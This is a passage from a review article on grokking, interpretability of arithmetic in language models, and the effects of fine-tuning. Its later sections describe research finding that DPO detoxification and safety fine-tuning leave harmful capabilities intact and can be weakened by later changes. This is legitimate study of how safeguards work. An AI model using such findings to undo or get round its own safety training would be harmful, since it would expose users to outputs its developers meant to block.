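Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network also grokked without weight decay. It was trained on squared error, which involves no softmax, and it generalized after 12,700 steps without decay and 13,400 with the strongest decay in that comparison. In contrast, transformers trained with cross-entropy and weak decay memorized the training data but did not generalize within 25,000 steps. We would expect this difference from softmax collapse, although the networks also differ in design.

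### A subspace computed before training

A limit on rank restricts how many directions a network can use, but not which ones. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated the directions from the task before training. Each row of an embedding matrix for S₅ is a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. An irrep of 4 × 4 matrices supplies 16 such lists, one for each matrix entry, and these span a 16-dimensional subspace.

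Jeong and colleagues call a subspace a target subspace if its irreps distinguish all the permutations and it includes every entry of the irreps' matrices. On S₅, the smallest candidates are the subspaces of the standard irrep and of its product with the sign irrep. For modular addition, the same construction gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency.

One study trained networks with one hidden layer on 40 percent of the S₅ table. Across 20 random seeds, the median network fitted the training data at step 390 but did not reach 95 percent test accuracy until step 64,050. When the embeddings and output weights were restricted to the target subspace, the median over ten seeds for reaching that accuracy was 150 steps, before the networks had fitted their training data. Without weight decay, restricted networks still generalized, at step 200, while unrestricted networks did not generalize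 within 100,000 steps.

The choice of directions mattered. Networks restricted to a random 16-dimensional subspace could not fit even the training data. The 16 strongest directions of a network that had already grokked allowed only about 97 percent test accuracy, because they left out part of the irrep. This helps explain why Mehendale and Chopra's rank limits did not speed up grokking, because a limited network still has to find the right directions and has fewer available.

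Restricting a network to the target subspace gives it much of the solution, so a faster result is not surprising. A graded version of the experiment is more informative. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings partway toward the subspace and left training otherwise unchanged. They measured alignment a, the share of the embeddings' squared norm inside the subspace. From 65 rotated runs, they fitted the formula

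steps to generalize ≈ 447 + 107 × a^(−3.16)

An alignment of 0.4 gives about 2,400 steps. Ordinary random embeddings have an alignment of 16/120, or about 0.133, for which the formula predicts 63,158 steps. The observed median was 64,050, even though the formula was fitted without the ordinary runs. Rotation toward random subspaces had no comparable effect.

Jeong and colleagues also removed the target subspace. If only the sign irrep remains, a network can tell whether each permutation is even or odd, and therefore whether the product is even or odd. This leaves 60 possible answers, so no network can get more than 1/60 of all pairs right. Each of the ten networks got 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, or 1.7 percent. The limit follows from the missing information, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not test their explanation of the delay.

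Ordinary runs give some support to that explanation. At step 10,000, the sign irrep made up 96 percent of the part of the logits that irreps explain, so the networks had learned parity but not how to compose permutations. The embeddings' median alignment with the target subspace later rose to 0.545 around the time of generalization and 0.905 at the end of training. Eight of the 20 networks generalized even though their alignment ended between 0.33 and 0.57, so the embeddings do not have to lie mostly in the subspace.

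To test whether alignment causes generalization, the researchers paused 20 runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7. These runs generalized a median of 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.1 times after an equally large rotation toward a random subspace. Alignment therefore affects the delay but doesn't fully explain it. By the fitted formula, a network that starts at 0.7 needs about 800 steps to generalize, whereas a typical run sped up 2.4-fold still needs about 27,000. The memorizing weights in the rest of the network may account for much of the difference, which would fit the competition that Varma and colleagues describe.

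The delay also depends on how quickly a network memorizes. When Jeong and colleagues updated the weights after each small batch of examples instead of after the whole training set, the median network memorized at step 15,200 and generalized at step 19,300. Measured in passes through the data, memorization came about three times later than with whole-set updates, and generalization came about 40 times sooner. Networks restricted to the target subspace still generalized much earlier than unrestricted ones.

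### Changing the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule. A learning rule here combines a method for calculating each neuron's training signal with an optimizer that turns that signal into weight changes. Their main networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, but the number of neurons that implemented it varied.

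With ordinary gradients and the Adam optimizer, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons. The measure counts neurons by the size a of their outgoing weights:

effective size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective size would be 154 if 154 neurons had equal outgoing weights and the rest had none. The researchers then rescaled the gradients of all neurons in this layer to the same size, keeping their directions unchanged. The effective size rose to 254, and average test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. In the ordinary networks, the circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay. Networks with equalized gradients also grokked, so this kind of concentration, like low rank, often accompanies grokking but is not necessary for it.

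A neuron fell out of use when its gradient was small compared with the parts of its update that did not depend on the gradient, such as weight decay. Reducing weight decay for these neurons had the same effect as equalizing the gradients. Circuits spread across more neurons lost less accuracy than concentrated ones when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but the concentrated circuits learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs rather than 1,540. Much of that advantage came from neurons that the addition circuit hardly used.

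Some learning rules led only to memorization, including feedback alignment, which sends error signals backward through fixed random weights, and a rule that used only the sign of each gradient. Sager and colleagues measured the component of the weights in directions that had no effect on the training answers. Its final norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 for the others. This fits the idea that weight decay has to remove unnecessary weight before the network can generalize. However, among runs with the same rule, the norm did not predict which would generalize, so it may reflect some other difference between the rules.

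### Which accounts fit together

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, suggests that many explanations describe the same process at different levels. The main accounts do make separate predictions, and researchers have tested them on different tasks:

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Where researchers have shown it |
| --- | --- | --- |
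| Circuit efficiency | Networks ungrok below a critical dataset size | Modular addition, with ungrokking on many other tasks |
| Lazy to rich | Smaller outputs or initial weights remove the delay | Handwritten digits, one-layer transformers, networks that imitate another network |
| Softmax collapse | Better numerical accuracy allows grokking without weight decay | Common grokking tasks, in MLPs and transformers |
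| Target subspace | Initial alignment with a precomputed subspace sets the delay | Operations on finite groups |

These predictions can all be true. Slow feature learning can explain why the general circuit develops late, and circuit efficiency can explain why it replaces the memorizing one under weight decay. Softmax collapse can explain why training sometimes stops before the general circuit takes over. The target subspace describes what the network has to learn, but only for tasks whose group structure is visible in the inputs. Jeong and colleagues leave it undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

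The accounts conflict when they make broader claims. Weight decay cannot be the general cause of grokking, since networks can grok without it. Circuit efficiency is at most a partial explanation. Random wandering is also an unlikely cause. When Jeong and colleagues increased the random noise in the gradients a hundredfold, the delay before generalization changed by a factor of only 1.1.

Swaroop and Jeong and colleagues also seem to disagree about how much of the solution exists at memorization. Swaroop found most of the needed frequencies and phases early, while Jeong and colleagues found that S₅ networks relied on parity for a long time. They can both be right, because Swaroop looked for patterns in the weights and Jeong and colleagues measured what contributed to the logits. How much of the solution exists at memorization may also differ between addition and permutations.

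The length of the delay is still hard to predict. Gning and Dohmatob can derive it from the settings of their simple model, but for S₅, Jeong and colleagues had to fit their formula to other runs on the same task. The formula's exponent varied from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and data splits, and they have not established the mechanism behind it.

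## Two-step reasoning and addition in language models

The networks described so far each learned one small task, often from a table that the researchers could write out in full. Language models learn from mixed text and see most of it about once. Researchers can check whether the findings from small tasks carry over by training a transformer with a language model's design on artificial facts, or by analyzing how language models do the addition they learned from ordinary text.

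### Grokking two-step facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can combine facts it has learned. For example, someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can complete "Barack's wife was born in". The network had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-step fact starts at an entity h, follows relation r₁ to a bridge entity b, and follows relation r₂ from b to the answer t. The network trained on all 40,000 single facts and on a random share of the two-step facts that 38,000 of them produce. The researchers kept the other 5 percent, the isolated facts, out of all the two-step training facts.

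The eight-layer network, trained on 7.2 two-step facts for each single fact, passed 99 percent training accuracy at around step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on unseen combinations of ordinary facts never exceeded 9.2 percent. This accuracy approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They replaced one input token so that the answer changed, copied the activity at one layer and position from that run into the original run, and counted how often the original answer changed. They also used the logit lens, which multiplies activity from a middle layer by the output matrix to show which tokens it already favors. The grokked network works in two stages:

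1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and place the bridge entity b at the position of r₁. They also keep r₂ available at its own position.
2. The layers from 5 to 8 combine b with r₂, look up the second fact and output t.

The bridge entity was present in layer 5 from the start of the delay. This is unsurprising, because the network has no access to later tokens when it processes r₁. Its computation there is the same whether or not a second relation follows, and the single facts train it to produce b at that position. The bridge entity's influence on the final answer grew during the delay. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly memorized which t goes with each combination of h, r₁ and r₂, and that it slowly built the second lookup.

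They explain the switch by circuit efficiency, the account that Varma and colleagues proposed for modular addition. If training contains N single facts and φN two-step facts, memorizing everything means storing (1 + φ)N facts, while the two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 2N. At φ = 9 that is 10N against 2N, and a higher ratio widens the gap. Consistent with this account, generalization came sooner at higher ratios and with stronger weight decay. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7 percent on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. However, few unseen combinations remained at that ratio, since the ordinary facts yield only about 19 two-step facts each and training covered nearly all of them.

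Wang and colleagues present the ratio as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. When they added entities but kept φ at 9, the delay, counted in passes through the data, hardly changed. The conflict is smaller than they suggest, because new entities increase what both circuits must store, whereas extra examples from a fixed addition table increase only what the memorizing circuit must store.

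### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

The two-stage circuit also explains why the network fails on isolated facts. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so those layers need their own copy of any fact used as a second step. Training does not push the network to store a fact there if the fact never appears as a second step. For isolated facts, the first stage still works and layer 5 holds the correct bridge entity and second relation, but the upper layers lack the fact needed for the second lookup.

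If this is correct, letting the upper layers use the facts stored in the lower layers should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, and the network began to combine isolated facts correctly, though much later than it learned to combine other facts.

The second task was to compare two entities, for example by age. Each of 1,000 entities had one of 20 possible values for each of 20 attributes, and the network had to state whether the first entity's value was lower, equal or higher. The network grokked this task too, and this time it succeeded even with facts it had only seen on their own. Causal tracing shows that the lower layers look up both values at the same time, one at each entity's position, and the upper layers only compare them, so the network needs only one copy of each fact.

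In a harder version, the researchers withheld some entities' values, so the network could work them out only from comparisons with other entities. The grokked network got 99.3 percent right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro-1.5, which received the facts as text, got at most 37.3 percent, while guessing would get 33.3 percent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison is of little use today. The more lasting result is that the network had inferred most of the missing values, although its training did not require this.

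### Delays in larger networks and in pre-training

Size alone does not remove these delays. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on the same small tables of modular addition. In one version, the codes for the first and second numbers differed by four swaps, so some symbols meant different numbers in the two positions. Seven of the 12 smallest networks grokked this version, compared with two of the 12 mid-sized networks and none of the largest. On the ordinary table with very weak weight decay, the counts were ten, eight and one, respectively. Lower learning rates and three times as much training did not get the largest networks to grok the version with differing codes.

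Long training can also fail to produce generalization. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.63 million parameters reached about 98 percent accuracy on familiar addition and subtraction problems. After 1.5 million training steps, it still failed all 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7.

The most direct study of grokking during pre-training on real text is *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), in which Li, Fan and Zhou examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed near its final value. They measured generalization on benchmarks for math, code, commonsense and chemistry, after lightly fine-tuning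 each checkpoint to follow instructions.

The model memorized different texts at different times. Only after it had memorized enough of them did its benchmark scores begin to rise, and they rose steadily rather than in a single late jump. Math and code needed more memorized texts than the other two subjects. When Li and colleagues matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, the groups that the model memorized later also had longer delays between memorization and improvement on the benchmark.

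They then recorded which experts each text passed through. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the texts' routes became more alike, and each route changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value.

This is weaker evidence for grokking than the toy experiments provide. The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun to rise, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate. Sorting benchmark questions by when the model starts answering them reliably also guarantees that each group shows a jump. The biggest difference from the toy experiments is in what "memorized" means. OLMoE trains on most texts about once, and Li and colleagues point out that its loss on a text can be low before it has trained on it, which is already a kind of generalization.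 They measure a delay between predicting text and answering questions, whereas Power and colleagues measured one between learning two parts of the same table.

Research on grammar has a similar complication. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers learn the nested structure of sentences long after their performance on familiar kinds of sentences has leveled off. For example, turning "the dog that can swim is asleep" into a question requires moving "is", the verb of the main clause. A network that moves the first auxiliary verb would wrongly move "can", but the two rules give the same result on simpler sentences. As *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out, a network that later learns the correct rule switches from one rule to another, not from memorizing to a rule, and the test sentences differ in kind from the training ones.

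*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies next-token training on natural language. It tests models at successive checkpoints on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and traces when they generalize and how their internal representation of the grammatical concept changes. By contrast, *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) predicts no separate phases in a small artificial language. It expects generalization to start at once and to be impossible to separate cleanly from memorization.

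### Size and remainder in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a circle alone cannot give the answer. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) still found waves in a language model that adds. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 percent of unseen questions correctly.

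The logit lens showed the answer forming gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. The researchers then took the Fourier transform of what each layer adds to the logits of the possible answers. Waves with long periods raise the logits of all numbers of about the right size. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 raise the logits of numbers that have the right remainder when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 10 raises the logits of 98, 108 and 118 equally, and a rough estimate of the size is enough to pick out 108.

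Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both:

| Removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this explanation. When the slow waves were removed from the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When the fast waves were removed from the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute the remainder. The claim about attention layers is less clear-cut, because removing the fast waves from both MLPs and attention layers did far more damage than removing them from attention layers alone. The MLPs must therefore compute some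 of the remainder too.

The waves came from pre-training. The number embeddings of GPT-2-XL and several other pre-trained models already contain waves with the same short periods. GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights had no such waves and reached 94.44 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95 percent from scratch. When the researchers gave it pre-trained number embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100 percent with all five random seeds.

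This differs from modular addition, where small networks learn the waves by themselves. One possible reason is that in ordinary addition a network can lower its loss a great deal by getting the size of the answer roughly right, while in modular addition a near miss does not lower the loss. Zhou and colleagues also found fast waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they gave four worked examples but did not fine-tune, so fine-tuning is not needed to create this representation.

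### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They gave each model a short instruction followed by an addition problem, covering all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively.

They describe the activity for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this is a helix, which circles around as it moves along a line. To test this, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and patched in activity for the right one. The real activity raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21 (86 percent as much), and a fit using powers of a raised it by only 3.09.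 A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

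The evidence does not fully establish that the models use the Clock algorithm. The researchers show a helix for each input and a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that turns the first two into the third. The Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so this evidence does not distinguish it from the Clock algorithm. The helix for a + b also explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behavior, and the researchers think this model likely uses a modified algorithm.

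The researchers give a good reason for a model to represent numbers with circles. A straight line fits GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when the researchers added numbers using only their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets over 80 percent. A small error along the line can give a neighboring number, and the circles correct such errors. The circles also affect which mistakes GPT-J makes, and more than 70 percent of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10.

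### Heuristics and lookup tables

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B before Kantamneni and Tegmark did, and came to a different conclusion. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also covers two Llama3 models. They gave the models bare problems in all four basic operations and kept only the ones each model solved. For Llama3-8B, their main example, the numbers went up to 1,000.

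Nikankin and colleagues first found an arithmetic circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, with a faithfulness of 0.96, measured by the right answer's logit. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the task. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, 226 − 68 = 158 activates one neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and might activate another that responds whenever the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer ends up with the highest logit. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

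An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems where that heuristic applies. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from its first checkpoint with good arithmetic to the last. The final heuristics accumulated gradually, and removing the matching neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic at every checkpoint. They found no sign that a better mechanism had replaced an earlier one. Addition in this model therefore shows nothing like the switch from memorizing to computing in grokked networks, at least after that first checkpoint.

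Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used another method, described in *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a sparse dictionary to stand in for a model's MLPs, then graphed how the dictionary's features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths, which together give 95. One estimates the sum as "about 92". The other determines the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

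That last-digit feature is also active in tables, astronomical measurements and citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same small lookup table in very different texts, so the table is more general than the word "heuristic" might suggest.

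### Where the readings disagree

| | Models | Addition problems | Main test | What it accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Short questions, numbers to 260 | Remove waves | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 5.9% or 27.1% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mainly GPT-J | Instruction plus a sum, numbers to 99 | Patch in fitted helices | 86% of the first number's effect |
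| Nikankin and colleagues | Mainly Llama3-8B | Bare problems, numbers and results to 1,000 | Sort and remove neurons | 91% of important neurons match a heuristic |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Bare sums of two-digit numbers | Trace features | Individual problems |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which interpretation is best. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, got their 0.96 by keeping the real circuit and neutralizing everything else. This result shows that they found the right parts, but it does not test their description of those parts.

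Much of the dispute is about vocabulary. All four groups found some activity that tracks the rough size of numbers and some that tracks their remainders. A neuron driven by the period-10 wave of a + b responds to every sum with a certain last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic. A neuron driven by a slow wave would look like a range heuristic. Even the lookup table might be partly a product of the method, because a dictionary trained to keep few features active at a time could split one circle of last digits into separate entries.

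The two explanations differ mainly over the middle of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model uses a common rule to build one compact representation of the sum, which later neurons read. In a bag of heuristics, many separate rules contribute to the answer, and no common rule is needed. The evidence from GPT-J favors a shared representation, since a helix for a + b can replace much of the actual activity at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons with fitted waves and kept roughly 75 percent of the performance, a stricter test than removing neurons. But the model could build a shared representation without a common rule. MLPs 14 to 18 could build the helix by multiplying waves or by combining many small lookups like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody has yet isolated that step in GPT-J.

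## Does fine-tuning erase abilities or hide them?

The drop in test accuracy that Varma and colleagues called ungrokking could mean either that the general circuit had disappeared or that it had been outweighed. Language models raise the same question, because they often get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that in such cases the model often still has the knowledge but applies it to the task differently. A different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can sometimes restore a lost ability. Accuracy at a single point in training therefore cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out.

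### Networks with known abilities

This question is easier to answer if researchers know in advance what a network can do. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used two kinds of network whose abilities can be known in advance.

The first kind comes from Tracr, software that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. One program counted the occurrences of the letter *a* in a string. Another sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest. The researchers then fine-tuned these transformers to count *b* or to return the letter at a different rank.

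The second kind of network, a transformer with about 3 million parameters, learned its abilities from data. It was trained on strings from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into longer sequences. Special tokens at the start of each string specified one of five kinds of task, such as counting the *a*'s in the last 40 positions. Fine-tuning then trained the network only to count *b*, at a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower than in pre-training.

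Jain and colleagues built a shortcut into the fine-tuning data. In a chosen share of the strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. If such a string has 12 *a*'s, it has 13 *b*'s, so a network that can already count *a* can get the number of *b*'s by adding one. They call such an added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation of an old ability that leaves it in place.

They also varied how often the network had been asked to count *b*'s during pre-training. When these questions had been rare and the shortcut was common, the network soon stopped answering questions about *a* correctly, and it counted *b*'s correctly only in strings where the shortcut held.

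Three tests showed that much of the old ability remained after fine-tuning. In the first, the researchers looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting of *a*. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability, while accuracy on the new task fell. Choosing neurons this way makes recovery more likely, but deleting neurons cannot build a counting procedure, so most of the old one must have survived. In one compiled network, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60 percent.

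The second test used linear probes on the output of each layer. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of *a*'s about as accurately as they did in the pre-trained network. This was true even when the researchers had trained the network to answer questions about *a* with the number of *b*'s.

For the third test, they retrained the network on its old task. It counted *a* correctly again within 100 to 1,000 steps if questions about *b* had been common in pre-training, and within about 3,000 if they had been rare. A comparison network that had learned to count *b* but not *a* took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate. The fine-tuned network therefore had a large head start if questions about *b* had been common, but a much smaller one if they had been rare, which is the case with the strongest evidence for a wrapper.

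The researchers repeated the probing and retraining experiments on a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, in one version by pairing requests for a twist with stories that had none. Afterward, a classifier found twists in 12 percent of its stories. Thirty steps of retraining on stories with twists raised this to 44 or 56 percent, depending on the learning rate. A control model that had never trained on stories with twists also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent after 30 steps. The classifier was only 92 percent accurate and the percentages fluctuated, but the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss on these stories than the control ever did.

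### When the old ability was really lost

In the same experiments, fine-tuning sometimes did destroy an ability. After the compiled counting network was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, retraining could revive the old ability, even with much smaller steps. After fine-tuning at 0.1 without the shortcut, the network no longer attended to the *a*'s, and retraining with small steps did not revive the ability. When the shortcut was always present, the network kept attending to the *a*'s even at 0.1, because counting them was still useful.

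The sorting network was easier to disrupt. Its first layer sorts the letters, and its last layer reads off the one at the required rank. Without the shortcut, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 changed only the reading step, and the network got 91 percent of the new problems right. At 0.001, fine-tuning also distorted the sorting step, and accuracy was only 29 percent. At 0.1, the network reached 99 percent even though fine-tuning had damaged the original sorting step, so good performance on a related task does not guarantee that the original mechanism is intact.

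In the networks trained on the grammar, the probes lost accuracy only when fine-tuning used the higher learning rate and the old ability helped with the new task only through the shortcut. Large steps are therefore most likely to damage an ability when the new task makes little use of it. These learning rates do not carry over to language models, because compiled transformers have unusually sparse weights and the researchers trained them with a different optimizer.

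### How preference training reduces toxic text

The wrapper experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked what direct preference optimization (DPO) changes when it makes a model less toxic. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. One can write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

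MLP(x) = sum over i of σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here σ is the layer's activation function. The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to the residual stream x, and the neuron adds the value vector vᵢ to the stream when it responds.

To find toxic value vectors, the researchers first trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activity for about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or not. The probe was 94 percent accurate, and its weights define a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. When they multiplied some of these vectors by the model's output matrix, the tokens with the highest scores were mostly swear words, insults and sexual terms.

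An intervention confirmed that these vectors contribute to toxic output. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the original model averaged a toxicity score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting one toxic value vector from the last layer's activity lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245.

DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The researchers trained the model on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. They had used the same probe to generate the toxic examples, so DPO trained the model away from the direction that the analysis later measured.

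DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons became less active, because the residual stream that reached them shifted away from their key vectors.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors there had moved in the direction opposite to the shift. They still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative output instead of zero. Suppose a neuron's output is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.01 along the direction of the shift. The neuron then adds 0.001 in that direction. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did this, they would add about 4.1. DPO can therefore redirect the model's activity without changing any one neuron much.

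Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. As with a wrapper, the old mechanisms remain, but the change is spread across the network, whereas Jain and colleagues could often locate the changes they studied in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because DPO penalizes departures from the reference model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. They did not test this explanation, and the penalty constrains the weights only indirectly.

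### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether the toxic neurons' reduced activity is enough to explain the drop in toxicity. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they set each of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to its average activity after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged.

They also tried a much larger set, every MLP neuron whose contribution to the toxicity direction had fallen during DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

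| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | All neurons with a reduced contribution changed | DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

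In GPT-2 medium, the 256 neurons lower the score by 0.080, which is about 24 percent of DPO's 0.335 reduction. Under a stricter definition that counts only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, the share is 19.7 percent in GPT-2 medium and less than 2 percent in each of the other models.

Yang and colleagues divide the larger set into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. DPO made the neurons that point toward toxicity less active and those that point away from it more active. Raising the activity of a neuron that points away from toxicity works as well as lowering the activity of one that points toward it.

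In GPT-2 medium, the larger set contains 57,501 of the 98,304 MLP neurons, selected because DPO had changed them in the desired direction, so its success is less surprising than it looks. DPO had moved most of the other neurons slightly toward toxicity. The test left those changes out, which probably explains why the larger set outperformed DPO in two models. The result shows that the toxicity direction is a good guide to the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

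A second experiment is stronger evidence because it used no information from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues changed the activity of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, and the sign of each change depended on whether the neuron pointed toward or away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though it made them somewhat worse at continuing ordinary text. Small changes across many neurons are therefore enough to produce an effect of this size.

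These results correct part of Lee and colleagues' account. The small, distributed weight changes appear in all four models, but avoiding a few toxic neurons explains only a minority of the benefit. The new account is also simplified, because it treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the four groups no longer separated cleanly.

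Both teams agree that DPO leaves intact most of what the model needs to produce toxic text. The safeguard depends on many slight shifts in activity, so later changes to the model can weaken it without adding any harmful ability.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

Toxicity is largely a matter of wording, but a chat model must also decide which requests to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* using another artificial grammar. Each input combined a task with the material to perform it on, and only the combination determined whether it was safe. In ordinary language, designing a bicycle or explaining the history of bombs is safe, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers trained small transformers to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and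 an unlearning method that also makes the unwanted answer less likely.

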